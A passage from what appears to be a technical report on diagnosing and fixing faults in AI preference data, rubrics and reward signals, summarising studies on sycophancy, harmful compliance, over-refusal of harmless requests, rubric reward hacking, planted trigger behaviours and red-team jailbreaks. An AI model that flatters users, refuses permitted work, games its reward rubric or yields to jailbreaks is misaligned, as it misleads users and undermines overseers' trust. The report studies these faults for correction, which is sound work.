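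In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a request for something crude, sexual or insulting, and the rejected response refused. The researchers tried three corrections and retrained the model after each. They measured harmful responses on 120 prompts from real conversations, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Correction | Pairs affected | Fall in harmful responses | Reported side effects |
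|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-ranked pairs | 30,000 | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels of the top-ranked pairs | 30,000 | 78% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests; slightly worse at mathematics |
| Remove all pairs that involve four of the 20 models | Not reported | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

For the two item-level patches, the probe did better at this size than rankings by an LLM judge or by gradients, which measure how an example would change the model's parameters. The probe cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for the LLM judge and $320 for gradients. The other two rankings did better when the fewest pairs were removed.

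### Whether the OLMo 2 comparison is fair

The source-level fix had the largest effect, but the comparison favours it. To choose the four models, Xiao and Aranguri looked at the 3,000 top-ranked pairs and found the models with the largest share of their accepted responses among them. They then dropped every pair in which either response came from one of these models. Their appendix does not give the number. If all 20 models contributed equally and each pair came from two different models, the share would be

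1 − (16/20 × 15/19) ≈ 37%

or about 139,000 pairs, more than four times the 30,000 in the item-level patches. The models probably did not contribute equally, so the real number could be quite different. A fair test would remove the same number of pairs by rank, and also the pairs from four models picked at random.

The 84% figure is also the best of several attempts. Four ways of ranking the pairs each pointed to a different set of four models. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 prompts one at a time and keeps the highest similarity. Because the rankings differ so much on which models are responsible, it is hard to say that these four were the root cause. The fix also beat swapping labels by only six percentage points on 120 prompts, and the researchers report checking the source-level fix for side effects only in mathematics.

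The experiment therefore shows that a source-level fix can work, but not that it works better than item-level patching when both remove the same amount of data. The source-level fix is easier to apply to the next dataset, because a developer can leave out those four models instead of ranking every new pair, but it discards many good pairs along with the bad.

None of the three corrections was a rule-level fix. GPT-4o chose the accepted response in every pair, including those where it preferred compliance with a harmful request to a refusal. The rubric, or how GPT-4o applied it, is therefore an obvious possible cause. The next dataset from the same process could have the same fault, even without the four models. Testing this explanation would require changing the rubric, regrading the responses and retraining.

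A team would also have to decide which flagged labels are wrong. One of the five top-ranked pairs concerned a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which some policies would allow. In one of the lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. A correction that favours refusals in general would encourage more refusals like that one.

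### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied the same probe method to another fault, with a very different result. They challenged OLMo 3 7B, the successor to OLMo 2, after it correctly answered factual multiple-choice questions, for example by asking "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Removing as many as 60,000 of the pairs the probe ranked highest did not lower the rate after DPO.

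A reviewer could have read all of the dataset's roughly 260,000 pairs without finding a label to correct. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs, and none of those showed a model giving up a correct answer. The labels did not reward agreement in general either. When exactly one of the two responses accepted a false claim by the user, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

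The cause was the choice of models that wrote the responses. In nearly half of the pairs, the chosen response came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. This is a cheap way to make preference data, because the larger model's response is usually better. But Qwen3-32B also gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often. When one model writes all the chosen responses and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

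reward(y) = ln[p(y | chosen model) / p(y | rejected model)]

where p is the probability that each model gives to response y. DPO therefore teaches the new model whatever distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one, including habits that have nothing to do with quality. Each pair carries a little of this information, even if its subject is cooking or programming.

Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the roles of the two models. The trained model gave in 35% of the time when Qwen3-32B was the chosen model and 0.6% of the time when Qwen3-0.6B was. Across 15 further training runs with other pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the result (R² = 0.76).

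The reversal identifies a cause but is not a usable fix, because it teaches the model to prefer the worse responses. The researchers suggest choosing models that give in about equally often, or having a judge select responses from a large pool. Training on only the half of the data made with such a pool raised sycophancy less than half as much as training on all the data.

*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* found something similar in supervised fine-tuning. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed two faults, blackmail and confusion about dates, while deleting the prompts did not. After deleting a prompt, a developer still trains on the original model's other responses.

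### Behaviours that survive filtering

Rosser and Lee (2026) tested attribution on seven common chatbot habits, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They took a version of OLMo 3 7B from before supervised fine-tuning and trained it on about 25,000 documents, 1% of the usual data. They then ranked the documents by influence on each habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For comparison, they removed the same number at random.

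For most habits, removing the top-ranked documents worked no better than removing random ones with any of the four families of ranking methods. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing 10% of the documents should have removed nearly all of these, but the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. Deleting the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

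Refusal was the exception, as it fell when the researchers removed the documents that a probe or an LLM judge ranked highest. When they added those documents to a dataset of coding problems, a model trained on the mixture began refusing again.

The ranking methods themselves might have been at fault, so the researchers tried them on a problem with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model learns a narrow bad habit and then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Each method had to choose 6,000 documents to remove:

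| Method of choosing documents | Share that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97% | 0% |
| Known source of each document | 100% | 0% |

Most of the methods can therefore find a concentrated cause, but this test was easy because the bad documents made up half of the data and came from a single source. It doesn't show that the methods would find a cause hidden in 1% of a varied dataset. The gradient method removed more of the bad documents than the activation comparison did but left twice as much misalignment, so some bad documents evidently contribute much more to misalignment than others.

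Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. Fine-tuning may teach the habits through weak signals spread over all the documents, as with sycophancy in OLMo 3. Or the model may already have them from earlier training, as part of a general "assistant" character that almost any fine-tuning brings out.

The researchers lean toward the view that the model already had the habits before fine-tuning. Training on coding problems alone produced all of them except refusal, although bold text and statements about feelings were less common. OLMo 3 had also been trained on similar conversations at an earlier stage. For most of the habits, the gap between the original and fine-tuned models shrank or disappeared when they started the original model's answer with "Okay" or counted only the answers in which it behaved like an assistant.

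When two of the tests were repeated on a model from before that earlier stage, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for statements about feelings. This result also fits the idea but doesn't prove it.

The low-cost set-up limits the findings. The fine-tuned model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official model, so the tests partly measured whether it behaved like an assistant at all. The study also concerns supervised fine-tuning, where a document has no rejected response. But it shows how a root-cause analysis can fail when it covers the wrong stage of training. If the model had a habit before fine-tuning began, editing the fine-tuning data doesn't remove its source. The developer has to change the earlier data or train the model against the habit.

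### Searching for the features that labels reward

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2025) describes a way to find the features that separate chosen from rejected responses without deciding in advance what to check, whereas attribution usually starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, even when the other response was toxic. Relabelling the harmful pairs made the trained model safer without lowering its general performance. The correction changes individual labels, but it follows from a diagnosis and, like a rule-level fix, applies to every pair with the same feature.

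Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) uses a model's internal representations to predict what DPO will teach before training starts. Goodfire reports that its predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what models went on to learn. It applied the method to Dolci, the dataset of 260,000 pairs in which Blank and colleagues studied sycophancy, and had mixed success in correcting the faults it found:

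- **Harmful requests in fictional settings:** the chosen responses often complied when a prompt presented a harmful request as fiction. Correcting these pairs stopped the loss of safety while keeping most of the gain in performance.
- **Invented links:** after DPO, the models gave more web addresses on sensitive topics, and nearly all were made up. The corrections only partly reduced this.
- **Flattery about physics:** the models praised users who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics. The corrections did not fully remove this either.

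Goodfire also planted a fault by adding goblins to some responses, which led the model to mention them in about half its answers. The method found the cause and removed the effect. A planted fault with such an obvious marker is easier to trace than most real ones. Goodfire also sells a product based on this work.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, ran a test in the opposite direction. They ranked the examples in deliberately harmful datasets by influence and trained models on only the top 10–20%. Models trained on a full dataset of insecure code gave "evil" answers about 1% of the time, compared with about 10% for models trained on the selected examples. They also showed mathematically that simple probes approximate their more elaborate method. The probes ran more than 20 times faster than gradient-based methods.

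In a similar experiment on sycophancy, Blank and colleagues trained a model on the 25,000 pairs that another selection method rated most sycophantic. The result was at most three percentage points worse than with 25,000 random pairs. Hardly any of the pairs that taught sycophancy stood out from the rest, unlike the most influential examples of insecure code.

### Attribution in reinforcement learning

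In DPO and supervised fine-tuning, the developer has a fixed dataset to search. In online reinforcement learning, the model trains on new responses it writes during training, called rollouts, which depend on what it has already learned. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution still works in this setting, using software called BehaviorTrace.

Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. He first fine-tuned the model briefly to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". He then gave a bonus to some responses containing "QZXBT" during the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In an earlier, very similar set-up, removing the responses that had received the bonus and retraining cut the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random responses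 changed nothing, so the bonus responses were a cause of the behaviour.

Among the steps where the model was learning, every attribution method did about as well as chance at finding the target responses. Across all steps, targets made up about 9% of responses but 38–42% of those that the main methods ranked highest. Ranking by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, reached 39–42% and matched or beat the best method in two of three runs. This is because the training algorithm learns nothing from a group of responses that all receive the same reward, and the bonus made rewards differ. A large gradient therefore indicated that the model was learning at that step, but not what it was learning.

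Looking at responses one by one gave unstable results. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the main method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in three runs with identical settings. When the second model generated a fresh set of responses, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Someone evaluating a single run could have concluded that the method worked or failed, depending on luck. The gradient of the planted word was more consistent, which suggests looking at particular words instead of whole responses.

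The study covers one small model, one algorithm and one artificial behaviour, so larger systems may differ. Nautiyal recommends comparing any attribution method with a ranking by gradient size and repeating the test over several runs. For a team that suspects its reward signal, changing the signal and retraining may be more reliable than searching for individual responses. In this experiment, a bonus in the code caused the behaviour, and deleting the responses it had boosted would not have stopped it from boosting more.

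### Why the results differ

The main reason is how widely the cause is spread across the pairs. Suppose each pair adds a small push toward a behaviour and the pushes add up. If 8% of the pairs supply 80% of the push, removing them leaves 20%. If all 260,000 pairs push equally, removing 60,000 still leaves 77%. Removing pairs can have even less effect than this. Blank and colleagues found that about 75,000 random pairs from the part of the dataset written by the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full level of sycophancy.

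In Dolci, Goodfire could correct compliance with fictional requests by working on particular groups of pairs, but sycophancy under pressure came from pairs across nearly the whole dataset. A team therefore has to judge separately for each fault whether item-level patches will work.

Removing pairs at random is an easy way to test whether the cause is concentrated in particular pairs. If removing the flagged pairs works much better than removing the same number at random, the cause is at least partly concentrated, and some of the responsible pairs are among those flagged. If it works no better, either the ranking is wrong or the cause is spread across the data, and the team should try changing the source or look at the model from before it was trained on the preference data.

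In the hypothetical audit, the clause's 4,500 errors all concern questions that the facts can't settle, so a probe built from such questions might find many of the errors. Someone would still have to read the flagged pairs to see that they fall under one clause.

Whether to swap a pair's labels or remove the pair depends on what is wrong with it. In the OLMo 2 pairs, one response usually complied with a harmful request and the other refused, so swapping the labels trained the model to prefer the refusal. Many of the pairs that Yeh and Li flagged had no good response, so swapping the labels still trained the model to prefer a bad one. The tests also differed. Xiao and Aranguri mainly measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, which extra refusal training reduces even if some of the original labels were right. Yeh and Li measured general quality, which every wrong swap harms.

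Model size may matter too, but the evidence is limited. Most of these experiments used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version, but Xiao and Aranguri tested their corrections only on the smaller version. Blank and colleagues found that larger models often gave in to users more, so a developer who uses the strongest available model to write the chosen responses may also be picking a sycophantic one.

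The choice of judge also affects the results. Researchers can check answers to multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems against a key, but most of the other scores depend on a language model's opinion. On Dolci, Goodfire's general tests found that DPO left sycophancy roughly unchanged, while Blank and colleagues found that it more than doubled when they challenged correct answers. The two groups used different base models as well as different tests. A team using only the general tests would not have known there was a fault to trace.

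## Experiments that rewrite the instructions, rubric or policy

Other researchers have tested rule-level fixes, which the OLMo 2 experiment did not, by rewriting instructions or rubrics and measuring the effects. Clearer instructions usually made labels more accurate or more consistent, sometimes by a wide margin. The effect on trained models is less certain because the best-known studies changed the rules and replaced human labelers with a language model at the same time.

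### Patterns copied from sample questions

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers wrote to test language models. The instructions for each dataset included sample questions. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's sample questions shared one pattern of wording, and 60.5% of the questions that workers then wrote followed it. In one dataset about how long events last, all three sample questions used "how long", as did 87.6% of the test questions.

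That alone doesn't prove copying, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. So the researchers had ten people write questions with and without seeing the samples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions about duration when the writers saw samples and 38% when they didn't. In a task about identifying who a text refers to, "what is the name" appeared in 32% of questions with samples and 8% without. The test was small, but it suggests that the samples caused much of the repetition.

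The repetition also affected models. One model trained only on arithmetic questions that followed the pattern scored 75.7 on test questions that also followed it and 31.8 on those that did not. The gap disappeared when the training set also included questions without the pattern, so counterexamples can repair this kind of fault. The study used about 29,000 counterexamples and did not test whether fewer would have been enough.

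### Asking workers to find the ambiguities

The workers in that study wrote questions, whereas preference labelers judge responses. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, tested instructions for judging. Their method has three steps:

1. Workers read the draft instructions, search for cases that the instructions don't settle, and give each case a short name.
2. The person who wants the labels decides how to label some of these cases and adds the decisions to the instructions.
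3. Other workers label the data using the new instructions.

The researchers used 40 images and questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?" They gave each of three questions two intended meanings, which made six tasks. For example, someone training a model to avoid animals might want wolves and foxes to count as dogs. Nine workers labelled each image. The table gives their accuracy on three of the tasks:

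| What the instructions included | Only dogs count | Wolves and foxes count too | Only animals that resemble dogs count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 75.6% | 70.1% | 47.8% |
| Random examples | 83.0% | 66.4% | 59.0% |
| Images of ambiguous cases | 88.0% | 89.5% | 68.5% |
| Names of ambiguous categories | 91.0% | 91.0% | 79.0% |
| Images and names | 91.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% |

In all six tasks, naming the ambiguous categories raised accuracy by 4 to 31 percentage points over instructions with no examples, and also did better than showing images alone. Workers evidently learned more from a general statement such as "statues don't count" than from a picture of one statue.

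Workers also applied the decisions to cases that the instructions didn't mention. In the task with wolves and foxes, they learned that robot dogs don't count, and their accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22% to 100%. But their accuracy fell from 100% to 91% on ordinary dogs and from 89% to 80% on another group of ambiguous images. The percentages imply about 45 judgements in each of these two groups, so each drop is only four judgements and could be chance.

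More votes would not have solved the original problem. With random examples in the instructions, workers were right on only 42% of the ambiguous images in the two tasks with the least intuitive meanings, and the majority of nine votes was wrong.

The set-up favoured the method, because the researchers chose some meanings specifically because workers were unlikely to guess them. They also found some of the test images by having workers search for ambiguous cases. The workers did find a problem the researchers had missed, which is that "toy dog" is also a term for small breeds. Before labelling starts, a team could likewise pay a few labellers to look for questions that a new clause handles badly.

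### The same judge with different instructions

When groups of people receive different instructions, their labels may also differ because the groups themselves differ. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) avoids this problem by giving one language model, Claude Sonnet 5, two sets of instructions for deciding whether a wrong answer showed a particular kind of reasoning failure. Two rounds of human review agreed on 83.5% of items, while automated raters with the original prompt matched the human labels on 51–53%, about what guessing would give.

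The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the exact instructions given to the human raters, which had a narrower definition and an illustrative example. Its agreement with the two rounds rose to 77% and 82%. The apparent difference between people and models came mostly from the difference in instructions. The researchers warn that raters who see the same example may agree because they all read the definition in the same narrow way, so their agreement doesn't show that the definition is right.

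*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested a revised codebook with clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Three people and 13 language models classified the same texts before and after the revision. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, but two small ones, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

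### Changing the form of the question

A team can also keep the criteria and change what it asks labelers to do. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 items from HH in two formats. In one, they rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose between two responses, or neither, and said how much better the winner was. The same two students judged each item in both formats.

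Overall agreement was about the same for ratings and comparisons (kappa of 0.48 and 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But only about a quarter of the items that caused a large disagreement among students in one format did so in the other. A student's ratings implied the same preference as their direct comparison only 60% of the time.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task than on the item. If so, a team that deletes every disputed pair may be deleting items that annotators would have agreed on if asked a different question. However, the students never repeated the same format, so some of the change may come from students contradicting themselves, as Ghafouri and colleagues found people often do. With only two judges per item, a single careless answer can also make an item look ambiguous.

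### Constitutional AI

When a language model does the labelling, a team can change a written rule and produce a new set of labels without hiring anyone. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed the best-known early version of this approach in *Constitutional AI*, partly because Anthropic's previous assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects and, after one objectionable request, could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation.

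The researchers traced the fault to the human labels. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, probably because their instructions asked them to compare harm and did not tell them to penalize evasion. "I can't answer that" is harmless, so they often preferred it. As with the mole pair, the labelers could follow the instructions correctly and still produce labels the team didn't want.

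Bai and colleagues replaced the human labels for harmlessness with model-generated ones. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and trained it on the rewritten versions. Then they generated preference labels:

1. The researchers wrote 16 principles, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say.
2. The model wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts.
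3. A language model received one randomly chosen principle with each pair and judged which response was better.
4. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
5. They used the reward model for reinforcement learning.

To change a principle, a team edits the text and repeats the steps from the third onwards. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and exaggerated responses, because too much training had made the model harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They reported that behaviour seemed to improve, but they gave no figures for the rewrite and also credited other changes, such as making the labels less confident.

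The final model was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers found it less harmful than the earlier assistant at a similar level of helpfulness. But the comparison wasn't entirely fair to the earlier assistant, because its training labels came from workers who chose the less harmful response, while the workers who compared the two models had new instructions to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this affected the scores. They also didn't have people redo the old labels under the new instructions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a better rule and how much from a different judge.

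### Rule-based rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe similar gaps in human labels. Some annotators who ranked responses to users considering self-harm preferred those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help people in other countries. The researchers attribute such problems to annotators falling back on their own assumptions when instructions leave something out, and say that fixing them often means relabelling or collecting new data.

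Their alternative breaks a policy into short statements that are either true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

total reward = reward model's score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is mostly one of these probabilities and each w is its weight. The researchers choose the weights by generating good and bad responses to the same prompts, then adjusting until the good ones lead by at least one point. This takes a few minutes on a laptop.

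In the invented example, suppose the reward model gives the unqualified "no" about the mole 1.5 points and the careful answer 1.0. The team adds the statement "gives a verdict that the facts don't support" with a weight of −2. If the statement's probability is 0.9 for the "no" and 0.05 for the careful answer, the totals become −0.3 and 0.9, so the careful answer now scores higher.

Mu and colleagues compared three models. One had learned only from data about helpfulness. Another had also learned from human safety labels, for which annotators rated four responses to each prompt. The last used the rules instead. In a blind evaluation by members of the research team, the results were:

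| Safety training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with rules avoided most of the unnecessary refusals but let through slightly more disallowed content. It needed only 518 responses labelled by people, which the researchers used to refine the prompts for the language model. When they cut the human safety data to the same size, the model trained on it did slightly worse on both measures than the one trained with rules.

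The human labels had already needed one repair, because the model refused every harmless request in the test set after the first training run. The researchers found that the data contained too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests, so the reward model had not learned that refusing could be wrong. This happened even though the annotators had detailed guidelines and months of experience with similar work. A model can therefore fail to learn a well-written rule if the sampled responses don't cover it.

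Rules can also offset outdated labels. Adding rules to a reward model trained on old safety data made the resulting model safer and reduced unnecessary refusals by 10%. The old labels still contributed to the score, so the rules corrected the reward without removing the source of the error.

The method depends on a capable judge. The largest model assessed the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the smallest. As in Constitutional AI, the experiment changed the judge as well as the form of the rules. A cleaner test would keep the same judge, rewrite one rule and regenerate the labels. It would then compare a model trained on those labels with one trained on an equal number of item-level patches.

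### How many examples one rule is worth

*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022) comes closer to such a comparison. Its "patches" are general instructions of the form "if c, then q", which makes them closer to what this report calls rules than to item-level patches. An invented example is "if a review calls a film sick, then the review is positive". The system first judges whether c applies to a text and then uses q to interpret the text.

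On two tasks, one to seven of these instructions worked as well as, or better than, up to 100 labelled training examples. Where they matched 100 examples, each instruction was worth roughly 14 to 100 of them. The instructions were also less likely to teach the model a misleading shortcut. But they guided a model as it answered rather than generating training labels, so the ratio may not hold for preference data.

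For preference data, much of the saving comes from cheaper relabelling. By Lambert's estimates, relabelling the 20,000 pairs under the invented team's faulty clause would cost $20,000 or more with people and less than $200 with an LLM judge. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) argues that retraining every group of annotators after each revision of the rules costs too much, whereas a language model reads the current text with every conversation.

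People don't always apply detailed rules. The same paper examined 91 conversations where the majority of human annotators disagreed with the majority of language models about the user's intent. Some annotators had misunderstood the task, even though the definitions may have been sound. They had put a conversation in only one category when several applied, for instance marking financial harm but not non-violent crime.

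### Rubrics as rewards

Rule-based rewards and Constitutional AI now have many successors. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trains models with a separate list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A mathematics problem with a known answer is a special case in which the only criterion is "matches the answer". The reward is commonly the weight of the criteria that a response meets divided by the total weight.

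Models can exploit the gaps in these lists. Suppose a rubric for the mole question gives two points for listing warning signs, two for recommending a doctor and one for a clear explanation. An answer that does all three but invents a medical study still gets full marks. *CARE* (2026) calls this problem incomplete coverage and distinguishes it from a flawed criterion, which a response can satisfy without being good. Rubric writers can fix incomplete coverage by adding a criterion, but they need to rewrite a flawed one.

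*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a better judge doesn't fix gaps in a rubric's coverage. A trained model beat its earlier version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared the responses without it. The rubric rewarded complete answers more than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors.

This damage can appear late. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked quality with a measure not used in training and found that it diverged from the rubric score towards the end. To counter this, the paper randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such remedies don't repair the rubric's defects, and tries to repair them before reinforcement learning starts. CARE instead updates the rubric during training as new ways of exploiting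 it appear.

### Auditing and repairing a rubric

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) measured the effects of two kinds of repair to rubrics that apply to many prompts. The researchers extracted the rubric criteria from four public preference datasets, including HH. They used the same LLM judge before and after each repair, so any difference came from the rubric.

One repair is to drop criteria that don't predict which response people prefer. For example, the responses in many pairs differ in length, but people may prefer the longer one only half the time. Selecting criteria this way raised the judges' agreement with human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%.

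The other repair makes the rubric harder to exploit. A language model reads each criterion and writes responses meant to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. A separate model, which doesn't see the scores, checks whether the responses violate that purpose. An assistant model then rewrites the criterion, for instance by limiting the score when a response makes unsupported claims. The researchers keep a rewrite only if fewer attacks succeed on held-out cases and agreement among judges doesn't fall much.

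This lowered the share of successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0%. The judges' agreement with each other and their accuracy in predicting human preferences (64.9%) barely changed. When the researchers ignored the effect on agreement, the share of successful attacks fell further, to 29.9%, but the judges became less consistent.

The results are modest. Without either repair, a rubric from an existing method, Auto-Rubric, reached 68.7% accuracy, and 29.7% of attacks succeeded, although most of its criteria applied to very few prompts. Human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations reported by the model that verified the attacks. On a smaller judge, the rubric with selected criteria did worse than no rubric.

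Roy and colleagues did not train a model with the repaired rubrics, and better judgements don't always produce better training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that asking LLM judges for more finely graded scores often improved the trained model without consistently making the judgements more accurate. A team therefore needs to test a new rubric by training a model with it as well as by checking the labels.

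### Criteria that change during grading

Most of these experiments assume that someone knows what the rule should be. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often work out the rule while grading. They call this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade responses, but reading the responses changes their criteria, and some criteria only make sense once people have seen a particular model's responses.

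A team that finishes its rubric before looking at any responses will therefore probably miss something. Drift also makes labels inconsistent, since a labeler may later abandon the criteria behind their early judgements. The team could record which version of the rules each label followed and redo the early labels once the criteria settle. It should still collect several cases before each revision, because adjusting the rules after every error also adds variation.

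For labels made by language models, Fang and colleagues recommend item-level patches for clear one-off errors and a revised prompt for systematic misreadings. If researchers aren't sure about a correction, they should keep both labels and record the reason for the change.

### Contradictions within a policy

Sometimes a rubric follows a policy that contradicts itself. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the company's board, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's costs. The researchers gave the requests to 12 models and measured how much the models' answers differed. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

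They then checked five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec, using three language models as judges. All five broke the Spec on 0.7% of the requests where they gave similar answers, and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. For example, the Spec's principles of assuming good intentions and restricting dangerous information conflict on some requests with a possible research use.

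The judges also interpreted the Spec differently. One flagged 48% of responses as violations or unclear cases, and the other two flagged about 36%. Their kappa was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote it. One judge accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because the omissions made it inaccurate. An LLM judge trained to follow one of these readings would be consistently biased toward it, even though the Spec's wording is unclear.

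The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Poor training could also make all five models break a clear rule. Because the researchers did not revise the Spec and retrain a model, the study helps locate unclear passages but doesn't measure the benefit of rewriting them.

### Growing rubrics and bad clauses

Each new exception gives a team a reason to add another clause, and some additions help. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that representative examples and extra context increased agreement between people and LLM judges, but that more complex rubrics tended to reduce it. The small models that did worse with a longer codebook also had difficulty with added complexity.

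Roy and colleagues therefore limited each criterion to 150 words, with at most two clauses against exploitation and one condition for when it applies. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends splitting broad criteria and removing those that favour the wrong response or repeat other criteria. If a team only adds clauses, its labelers and judges will eventually be unable to apply the rubric reliably.

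Teams can find some faults in guidelines before labelling begins. *Thomson* (2026) cites an analysis of human evaluation guidelines in language research, which found that 77% had at least one recurring flaw, such as an undefined term, an unclear scale or an unaddressed edge case. The paper recommends checking a draft for these flaws before giving it to expert annotators.

A rule that passes such a check can still be wrong, and because labels are easy to regenerate, the error can spread quickly. In Constitutional AI, each of the 16 principles guided about 11,400 of the 182,831 comparisons. One bad principle could have affected all of those, but choosing principles at random limited it to that share. A bad clause in a rubric that a judge is given with every pair could affect every label. An LLM judge may apply an absurd clause thousands of times overnight, whereas people might ignore it or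 complain about it.

Checking the new rule against a familiar benchmark isn't enough. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) found that rubric edits that preserved a judge's benchmark results could shift its preferences on other subjects, and that a model trained on those preferences learned the shift.

Before relabelling all 20,000 pairs, the hypothetical team could label a sample under both the old and new clauses and have experts read the pairs whose labels changed. If the experts found no new mistakes in 300 randomly chosen changes, the share of mistakes among all such changes would probably be below 1%. They should also read some pairs that the clause was never meant to govern, in case the judge has started applying it to them.

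## Training on red-team failures or on the principle behind them

After a red team finds a failure, a developer faces the same choice as after an audit finds bad labels. It can write good responses to the failed scenario and others like it and train on them, or it can find out why the model fails and aim the training at that cause. The first option works like an item-level patch, even with thousands of examples, because it doesn't address the cause. Anthropic tried both on the same fault. Training on scenarios like the test reduced failures on the test but did not improve the model's behaviour in separate audits.

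### Repeated find-and-fix cycles

Microsoft used a "break-fix" cycle to train its small Phi-3 language models, as *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes. Each round had five stages:

1. Collect safety data, including new examples based on the red team's reports.
2. Train the model on this data mixed with ordinary preference data.
3. Score several versions of the model on safety and quality tests.
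4. Give the most promising versions to an independent red team.
5. Use the results to decide what the next round should address.

After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to a set of the red team's prompts. The red team's reports had also guided the training, so this drop is weaker evidence about attacks that nobody had tried. A later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, resisted well-known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) in four languages, but role-play over several turns still led it to produce harmful content in all four.

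The finished models also refused many harmless requests. On a public test, Phi-3-medium refused 79% of harmful prompts and 12.4% of harmless ones. Meta's Llama 3 did better on both, refusing 81.5% and 2.4%.

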